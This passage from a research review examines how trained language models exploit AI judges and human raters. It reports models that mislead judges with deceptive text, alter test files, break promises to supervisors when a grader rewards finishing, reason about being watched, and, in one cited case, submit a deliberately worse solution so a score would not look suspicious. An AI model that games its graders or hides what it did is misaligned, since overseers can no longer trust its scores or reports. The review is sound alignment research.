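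In another version, they instructed the policy to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the usual peak. With the weakened judge, the policy seems to have spent about a fifth of the run learning to disregard the instruction, and it exploited the judge only after that. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that solving the problem was at first an easier way to win than exploiting the judge. That would also explain the main curve, in which accuracy rises while it is easy to improve and exploitation takes over later.

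They also tested debate, in which the policy plays a second role as a critic who argues against each solution before the judge decides. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, which recovers

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. That matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge as well, and debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

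In every set-up that Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried, a single policy trained on the AI judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. But all of these experiments used mathematics, and the policy and judge came from the same company and had similar designs and training data. The results show that a policy can exploit a fixed AI judge within one training run. They don't show whether people checking the same solutions would have taken longer to exploit, because no version used human raters.

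### When the policy fools the reference standard too

Most requests have no answer key, so *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference standard. The researchers had it score answers from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

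When judges scored immediately, their scores diverged from the large model's, as they had in mathematics. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the scores the large model gave those policies fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters made the large model's scores peak higher and fall later but didn't prevent reward hacking. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, didn't prevent it either.

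A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained against reasoning judges stopped doing the tasks and instead produced text that misled the judge into giving high marks. Reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem because the large model's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, along with the small judges' scores. The researchers discovered the misleading text when they read the policy's answers, and it appeared consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but it still failed to detect it.

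The same approach also earned high scores from another AI judge. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on harder general requests. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those requests and 90.8% in creative writing. Policies built on the two Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark, so the approach doesn't always transfer to a new judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the two judges may share more weaknesses than judges from different companies would.

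If the researchers had looked only at the curves, they would have reported a cure for reward hacking. By reading the answers, they noticed that the model had learned to exploit an error that at least three AI judges made. But they were experts looking for an explanation, not paid raters working quickly, and the experiment collected no ordinary human ratings.

The way the researchers built the reasoning judges may have contributed. When they trained such judges without having them imitate the large model's reasoning, the policies scored high with the small judges but not with the large one. Imitation may thus have given the small judges the large model's particular weaknesses along with its skill, so that the same outputs earned undeserved high scores from both. That would resemble preference leakage, except that the transfer is between two judges instead of from a judge to a policy.

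A judge's agreement with the large model on ready-made answers was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. One judge scored answers without reasoning first, using criteria that the large model had written for each request. Its agreement with the large model was 0.897, where 1 is complete agreement. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.893. Yet the large model gave low scores to policies trained against the first judge and high scores to those trained against the second. Disagreements with the large model are a small part of the test, but a policy trained for hundreds of steps can come to produce mostly answers that the judge and the large model score differently.

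*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found a milder mismatch on medical and scientific questions. One of its judges, GPT-OSS-20B, marked each criterion in two formats, true-or-false and a 0-to-10 scale. Its verdicts were less accurate on the scale, as measured by a vote of three stronger models, yet policies trained on the scale did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups of answers. A stronger AI judge gave the final scores here too, and it could have missed shared errors, as the large model did with the Llama policy.

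### Wrong answers that more judges accept

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also used an answer key but had the model being trained judge its own answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged them without the key. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using DPO, an algorithm that makes the accepted kind more likely without a separate reward model. Zhou repeated this process and tested the resulting model on 1,319 new problems.

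During training, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between it and the judge's acceptance rate didn't widen. The judge's verdicts, not the training method, therefore caused the inflated acceptance rate.

A simple formula shows what limits such inflation. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

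$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am$$

With 20% accuracy, 91% of wrong answers accepted and 4% of right answers rejected, the gap is 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.04, or about 72 percentage points. The average gap over three runs was 74 points. Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong.

The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a bare format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. There was no inflation on a set of factual questions that it mostly answered correctly. The 74-point gap is therefore close to a worst case for this model. But developers often train models on tasks the models mostly fail, because they have the most to learn from them, and the formula allows large inflation on such tasks.

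Other judges, which had taken no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

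Every judge accepted more wrong answers, so the policy hadn't only found quirks of its own judging. The increase ranged from 9 points for Llama to 26 for the policy itself. It was at least 20 points for the larger Qwen models, which is consistent with judges from one family sharing weaknesses. Gemma's result is harder to interpret because it already accepted so many wrong answers that its rate had little room to rise.

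Using a different judge in training reduced the problem but did not remove it. When Llama judged the Qwen policy, the final gap was still 40 points, and Llama being stricter from the start may partly explain the reduction. When the reward required all three families to accept an answer, training raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

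A judge's mistakes can be exploited without training. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose the one it judged best. With only one program to choose from, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so choosing from more programs mainly selected for mistakes the model couldn't detect.

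The judge could often have caught the errors. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when told to solve the problem itself, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The policy was exploiting the judge's tendency to accept the answer it was shown, not a lack of mathematical knowledge. Making the judge answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that it can check for an exact match, so it doesn't extend directly to essays or advice.

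Exploitation also didn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. Most of the models in these experiments are small, and no human raters saw the wrong answers. A rater who checked the calculations would reject them, but one who only skimmed the solutions might accept many of them.

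### Training on human judgements

A policy trained on human judgements can exploit the reward model, producing answers that it scores highly but people dislike, or exploit the raters, producing answers that they like but shouldn't. New human ratings reveal the first failure. The second looks like success in those ratings, so detecting it also requires an answer key or an expert check.

Wen and colleagues tried to demonstrate the second in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the output. They reported that training made the models better at convincing people without making them better at the tasks. Zhou presents the work on AI judges as a counterpart to this result, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton cite it as showing that human feedback can encourage convincing but false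 answers.

However, most of the reward in these experiments didn't come from human preferences. For the story questions, one version used a reward model trained on people's votes between chatbot answers, and another used a reward model built for the task. For the programs, the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem. People served only as evaluators at the end. The experiments therefore test whether models trained on imperfect substitutes for human judgement go on to fool people, not what happens when people supply the scores.

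Researchers later found a more serious problem in the code. It cut each story to a few hundred words before passing it to the policy, so the policy lacked the information to answer most questions. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. Neither model could check whether a quotation was genuine. In reruns of the original set-up, the trained policy settled on one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time, inventing evidence to support it.

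The same researchers then repeated the story experiment that used the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could read the whole story, gave the reward model the text as well, and let the policy reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with reward. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but reward and accuracy still didn't move in opposite directions. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, and the newer model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

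Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in training software and that withholding the story simulates people who have no time to read it. Some human raters do lack the time, but if neither the evaluator nor the policy has the information needed for a correct answer, training can improve only persuasion. The replication covered one of the three kinds of reward and included no human evaluation, so it weakens the evidence but doesn't show that the effect is absent elsewhere. In the programming task, which nobody replicated, the software truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions.

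A commercial product provides better evidence that people can reward the wrong thing. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and the company said that user ratings had contributed. This was an accident, not an experiment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that a flaw human ratings helped produce can reach a released model.

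Users rate replies to their own questions, often about their own opinions or work, and may enjoy being told that they are right. The paid raters who supply most training labels usually judge replies to strangers. This could explain why the online workers who compared edited answers for Bharadwaj and colleagues showed no preference for flattery. How easily a trained model can exploit a rater may depend as much on whether the rater has a stake in the answer as on whether the rater is human.

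### The same training with different labels

To compare human and AI evaluators directly, an experiment must keep the policy, requests and algorithm the same and change only the source of the labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, came close to this with models that are now several generations old. They started with a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 requests, and collected labels for them from three sources:

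- 16 paid online workers who had passed a qualification test
- GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt
- a simulated crowd of 13 AI annotators, made by varying the model and the prompt, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random

The sources differed greatly in consistency. Dubois and colleagues found that one label disagreed with the majority of three others 10% of the time for the single GPT-4 prompt, 35% for people and 43% for the simulated crowd. They trained a reward model on each source's labels and optimized against it with increasing intensity, using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes many answers and the reward model picks one.

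With labels from either humans or the simulated crowd, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose and then fell as optimization continued. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate didn't fall. At face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if AI judges were easier to exploit.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that noise is part of the reason. Noisy labels make a worse reward model, and the policy then exploits its errors. The random flips show how large the cost can be. If an annotator prefers answer A with probability $p$, flipping a quarter of the labels changes the observed probability to

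$$p' = 0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

The random flips move every preference halfway towards an even split, so a 70% preference becomes 60%. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the reward model needs about four times as many labels, and the 10,000 flipped labels are worth at most about 2,500 clean ones. In another test, the researchers added only the random flips, without the variety of annotators, and overoptimization still seemed to appear, which supports their explanation.

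But people evaluated the policy trained on human labels, and GPT-4 evaluated the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, which weakens the comparison between the curves. A reward model can easily imitate a consistent judge. If the imitation is accurate, optimizing against it will keep raising the judge's own score whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge's biases, so we can't tell from the GPT-4 curve which is happening.

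Dubois and colleagues did have people evaluate one policy from each source, all trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Labels used in training | Win rate according to people |
| --- | --- |
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated crowd with flipped labels | 43% |

People also saw an improvement in the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, so the rise in GPT-4's ratings didn't come entirely from the policy exploiting its judgments. The improvement was about half that from human labels, but the people who scored the policies came from the same pool of workers as those who supplied the human labels, which favours the policy trained on those labels. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the human-label policy's five-point lead is about twice the error on the difference. People scored the GPT-4 policy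 at only one stage of training, so nobody knows whether their ratings would have started to fall while GPT-4's continued to rise.

The simulated crowd gives the clearest sign that AI and human ratings can diverge. Training on the crowd's labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% as judged by the 13 AI annotators without the random flips, but the win rate as judged by people went from 44% to 43%. If noise had just ruined the reward model, the AI annotators' ratings shouldn't have improved either. The reward model had evidently learned something that raised the AI annotators' ratings but not people's. Length may have been part of it, but people in this experiment also preferred longer answers, so something else must have contributed too.

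Noise and bias could both have affected the results. The human labels in this experiment were very noisy, which probably contributed to a decline that human raters could see. The single GPT-4 prompt had little noise, so its own scores would not have shown any exploitation of its biases.

The fall in human ratings means the policy must have been exploiting the reward model's errors, which people could see and didn't share. If it had been exploiting people, their ratings would have kept rising. Overoptimization against human labels is thus a failure of the fitted network, and it is weak evidence that people themselves are easy to predict. The earlier rise in human ratings is harder to interpret. Answers more than doubled in length during training, and both people and AI annotators preferred longer answers, so some of the early gain may have come from exploiting a bias that both kinds of evaluator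 have.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a fitted reward model with direct AI judging, though neither represents people alone. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same requests with the same budget, changing only the reward. One version used Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers selected its preference data with help from both people and AI. Another used a single overall score from a Qwen3.5 judge.

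| Reward | Explicit instructions followed (IFEval) | Writing score (WritingBench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |

A program checks the explicit instructions, such as limits on length, so the first column is the safer reference standard. In that column, training against the AI judge produced a clear improvement and training against the reward model produced none. On writing, which an AI judge scores, the reward model did better. It may have taught better writing or a style that AI judges score highly, and the benchmark can't separate the two. The Qwen judge is also larger and newer than the reward model, so the difference in the first column could come from ability rather than from how each supplies the reward.

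Weng and colleagues improved on both by having the judge check a list of requirements written in advance for each request and adding programs to test the explicit requirements. The policy trained on this combined reward scored 69.2 for following instructions and 59.3 for writing. The programs account for most of the extra gain in following instructions, since the score without them was 65.7. Weng and colleagues also had AI judges and three non-experts compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, but they describe the human comparison as a sanity check that lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions.

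## Do trained models form beliefs about what grades them?

In this research, a grader is any process that scores a model's output, including a test program. Reward curves look the same whether a model is reasoning about its grader or has only formed habits that suit the grader. To tell the two apart, researchers have read what models write while working, and have changed what models believe about their graders to see whether the models' behaviour changes too.

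### What o3 wrote about its graders

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write text called a chain of thought before they answer or act. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked o3's chains of thought through a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, reasoning about whether hidden tests will run on the model's code is metagaming, even if no such tests exist.

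Their clearest figure is for a narrower behaviour, the model remarking that it may be in a test of alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Over this stretch of training, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although o3 wasn't training on tasks of that kind, and stayed at zero in capability tests. Metagaming as a whole rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a test that pressed the model to falsify log readings, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

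The model's guesses about its grader depended on the task. In the log test, it speculated that a language model might score how believable its report was, or that the score might depend on certain keywords. On an impossible coding task, it considered that hidden tests might run after it submitted. When its instructions forbade using code for calculations, it reasoned that "they" would see that it had run code. The model seems to expect that something will check its work and to guess the details from the situation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often it has an AI judge in mind rather than a person or a test program.

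The model's vocabulary was also imprecise. During training, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the task. In the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, the model wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and used "Redwood" loosely for things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

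The released o3 has also mentioned an "OpenAI autop grader", but a specific-sounding name like this is weak evidence that the model has learned what is scoring it. The model uses "autop" in so many different ways that the word is more likely a shorthand for testing software in general. Its original training text might have described such a grader, but the word was nearly absent when the capabilities training began and became much more frequent as it went on, which suggests that o3 developed the usage during that training.

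Some of the model's beliefs were plainly wrong. In real use, a manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In all the confirmed cases, the model showed no awareness that it was in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give examples of mistaken beliefs but don't report how often the beliefs were wrong. That error rate matters most for predictability, because a model with wrong beliefs about its judge can't use them to predict the judge's mistakes.

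Later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on metagaming from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming late in capabilities training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding task that can't be completed | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

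In the log test, the share of samples in which the model misbehaved also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still have reasoned about oversight but stopped writing this down. The chain of thought isn't enough to tell which, since it shows only what the model writes.

### Is this gaming or ordinary reading?

Critics object to treating such transcripts as evidence of gaming. A language model receives only text, and it interprets any request partly by working out who would write it and what they want. Reasoning about how someone will assess a task can simply be a way of working out what counts as doing it well. The text also doesn't show whether the model is meant to consider grading. Two people may write nearly the same coding problem, one thinking the grading shouldn't concern the model and the other hoping it will consider how its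 work will be marked. The model can't tell which is the case without reasoning about the author, and that reasoning may itself count as metagaming.

One of the published transcripts illustrates the difficulty. In it, the model has to say whether a piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It is hard to see how a model could answer without thinking about oversight.

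Schoen and Nitishinskaya, however, say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and in one of their tests the model reasoned more about oversight but misbehaved about as often as before. Although the boundary of the concept may be blurred, some transcripts are clear examples of it, unlike the ambiguous one about developers. In these, the model considers whether anyone could detect that it had broken a rule, even though nothing in the task mentioned a monitor.

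Whichever side is right, a model that works out what its judge rewards, even innocently, has formed a belief about the judge. Having that belief doesn't mean the model will act on it against the wishes of the people it works for, and transcripts are poor evidence of whether it does.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied that question experimentally in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is close to the stronger sense of prediction, in which the policy represents its evaluator.

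Stating the grader's preference in the prompt sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes asking a late o3 checkpoint (a copy saved during training) for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4. But a capable model may recognize this kind of set-up. In other trials, models took the stated preference for a trap and sided with the user because they thought the real grader would reward that, so the test couldn't distinguish them from obedient models.

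The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's parameters, by fine-tuning it on invented documents:

1. They chose a point of coding style on which nothing important depends and which has two exclusive options, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They wrote a description of a world in which an automated OpenAI grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes, and another in which OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes.
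3. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, with roughly 10 million tokens in all.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets of documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotes.

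Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other party, $f$ one option and $\neg f$ its opposite. If $R$ is the share of a copy's outputs that show $f$, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader rewards $f$, and the second from the copy that believes the grader rewards the opposite. If the first copy uses double quotes 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership over the grader would have a negative gap.

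The second party was added because an earlier version without it failed. A model that wants to please users may conclude that they like whatever the grader rewards, and so follow the grader to please them. In one early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that fictional EU law required, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences prevents this reasoning. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show AI models obeying it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

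For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert the two rates to log-odds before subtracting:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the first formula. The conversion matters when a model almost always or almost never uses a style, because its rate can then change only a little even if the belief has a strong effect.

### Siding with the grader

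The team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used three points of style and the six possible pairs of four parties (the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law). With two directions for each pair, every checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned versions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against each of the other three parties, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have widened too. The gap in the grader's favour grew a lot on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise, but less on two of the other main tests, where some pairings showed no clear rise.

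A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
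| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished work. Only documents describing a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. This would fit a model that already expected graders to reward finished work, although the experiment can't establish what it believed beforehand. A second honesty test, based on falsifying reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

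How far we can trust these gaps depends on whether the method finds the right answer when we already know it. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, which was the least effective of the three, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

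They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. These models had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the test files. On the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward hacking more strongly than Kimi did. None of the documents mentioned altering test files, so the training seems to have taught the models more generally to attend to whatever they believed a grader wanted, even on a trivial point of style.

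All the evidence on how the gap changes over ordinary training comes from one run on mostly short coding tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't take effect.

Anthropic's models provide some independent support. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that being aware of a grader isn't the same as working to please it, but the Fable 5 result suggests that the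 representation helped the model earn reward.

We can learn little from these experiments about whether models form different beliefs about AI judges and human raters. The grader in the invented documents is always an automated scorer of code, and people appear only as users or company leaders, who don't score the model. The growing preference for the grader over users could therefore have nothing to do with the grader being a machine. A model trained just as intensively on human ratings might come to attend to its raters in the same way.

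The closest thing to a belief about a human checker appears in an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. A model that had accessed the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may not have had a human in mind, but it expected the checker to have a sense of what is plausible, which a test program doesn't have.

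### Learning a judge's weaknesses by reading

A belief about a grader helps a policy only if the belief is specific enough to act on. Believing that the judge probably likes good formatting may earn the policy a little extra reward, but a list of the judge's known errors would be far more useful. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model can use such a list.

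Researchers first fine-tuned a model on documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, each a feature they score too highly. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. Afterwards it also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so, so it must have learned about them from the documents. Training on the 47 taught it the general practice of producing whatever reward models were said to score too highly.

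For this kind of exploitation, the policy needs only a description of its evaluator and a reason to use that description. Trial and error alone can't produce it, and unlike self-simulation, it doesn't require the policy to resemble its evaluator.

Research papers contain many such descriptions of real AI judges. They report, often by model name, which judges favour markdown, which accept padding and how strongly flattery affects them. If developers train new models on text that includes these papers, a policy could begin reinforcement learning with some knowledge of its judge's weaknesses, which could make the judge easier to predict. o3's guess that a language model might be scoring its report shows that a model can at least think of that possibility.

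The effect in ordinary training is probably much weaker than in these experiments. Højmark and colleagues trained their models on thousands of consistent documents and dropped two standard precautions that keep a model from bringing up implanted facts where they don't belong. Even so, the models often failed to recall the facts on some tests. Real papers on judge bias are a tiny part of a model's training text, and their findings conflict, for example on whether current judges favour long answers at all. A model would also have to work out which judge it faced, and o3's vague references to watchers and scoreboards don't suggest that it could.

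Written knowledge could equally help a policy predict people, since training text contains much more about people than about any AI judge. That information also goes out of date more slowly. A paper on GPT-4o's biases is of limited use to a policy judged by a model released after the paper. But a description of a particular judge applies to all of that judge's verdicts, while a finding about people applies better to a pool of raters, or to a reward model fitted to their ratings, than to any one rater.

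None of these studies compares a model's beliefs about AI judges with its beliefs about human raters, or measures how accurate those beliefs are. The contrastive method could make the comparison if one set of documents described an AI judge that rewards double quotes and the other described paid human raters who reward single quotes. This would show whose approval the model gives more weight to, but not whose mistakes it can predict, because the researchers invent the preferences and there is no real evaluator to check its predictions against.

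## Are AI judges easier to check and correct than human raters, and how far does that help?

Developers can test an AI judge in ways they can't test a person. They can show it the same answer a thousand times, change one sentence to see whether the score moves, and save the exact version that passed. If they find a fault, they can change the judge's instructions or parameters and repeat every test. Human raters get tired, remember answers they've already seen, and leave for other jobs. A new guideline only works once they have all learned to apply it the same way.

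Zhou and colleagues collected about 141,000 judgements from 18 AI judges to measure 12 biases, testing them on up to 4,504 pairs of answers before and after editing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used only about 1,500 human votes.

A consistent judge may also train models better, because noise in the scores slows all learning, including learning to do the task well. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trained small models to summarise forum posts on human preference labels, about a third of which they had deliberately made wrong at random. The resulting summaries beat reference summaries 65% of the time, compared with 80% after the same training on the original labels. If the judge rewards the right things, a policy that can predict it has learned what good work looks like, so on this view predictability does harm only where the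 judge is wrong.

A policy also learns a judge's biases faster when the judge's scores have little noise. If a better argument earns two points and a neat heading earns one, removing the noise helps the policy learn both sooner. The case for AI judges therefore depends on how much of their bias developers can find and remove.

Training on human labels has part of this advantage, because developers can also rerun, test and modify the reward model fitted to those labels. Seven of the 18 judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were reward models. But developers can't cheaply retest the people who supplied the labels.

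### An audit by paired edits

Measuring a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers isn't enough to reveal its biases. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested each agreed with human labels on 83% of the unedited pairs. Edits then overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge rewards a confident tone. A language model writes a confident and a plain version of each of 400 answers, keeping the content the same. Someone then checks a sample for other differences, because if the confident versions are also longer, the audit will partly measure length. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, except when they were testing for length bias.

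The judge then compares each pair in both orders, so that position bias cancels out. Suppose the confident version wins 62% of the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the confident tone is worth

$$b = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49 \text{ points}$$

Human raters should compare some of the same pairs. If they choose the confident version half the time, the judge's preference differs from theirs by the full 0.49 points. If they also choose it 62% of the time, they share the judge's preference, and making the judge agree better with people won't remove it.

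The developer can now rewrite the judge's instructions, subtract the estimated bonus from the scores of confident answers, or retrain the judge. The developer should then retest the judge on new pairs, preferably written by a different model, and on ordinary pairs to check that it still identifies good answers. Some pairs should have a confident answer that is the better one, because a judge that had learned to mark down confident answers would otherwise pass.

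### What corrections achieve

Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024), an early correction, adjusts a judge's results without changing the judge. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. This makes a ranking of finished models fairer, but training a policy requires a corrected score for every answer.

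To retrain the judges, Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers, each with subtle errors and a prominent feature such as length or flattery. They then trained the judges to choose the better answer over all the others. The table compares this with training on the ordinary pairs alone.

| Judge and training | Correct verdicts overturned by edits | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
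| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| The same, trained on ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| The same, with biased bad answers added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B reward model, ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| The same, with biased bad answers added | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary pairs | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
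| The same, with biased bad answers added | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The retrained judges made far fewer of these mistakes, but all three scored lower on JudgeBench, a separate test of judging ability, by 2.6 to 4.0 points compared with ordinary training. Their results on three other benchmarks changed little on average.

The last column shows that the retrained judges did five to seven points better on edited pairs than on original ones, whereas an unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. For features of style such as length and confidence, both the training and the test added the feature only to bad answers, so the judges may have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. The edited pairs may also have been easier, because the filter had removed those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with people, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no such training, was about two points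 less accurate on the edited pairs. If the retrained judges are now biased against such features, a policy could earn reward by making its answers too short or too hesitant.

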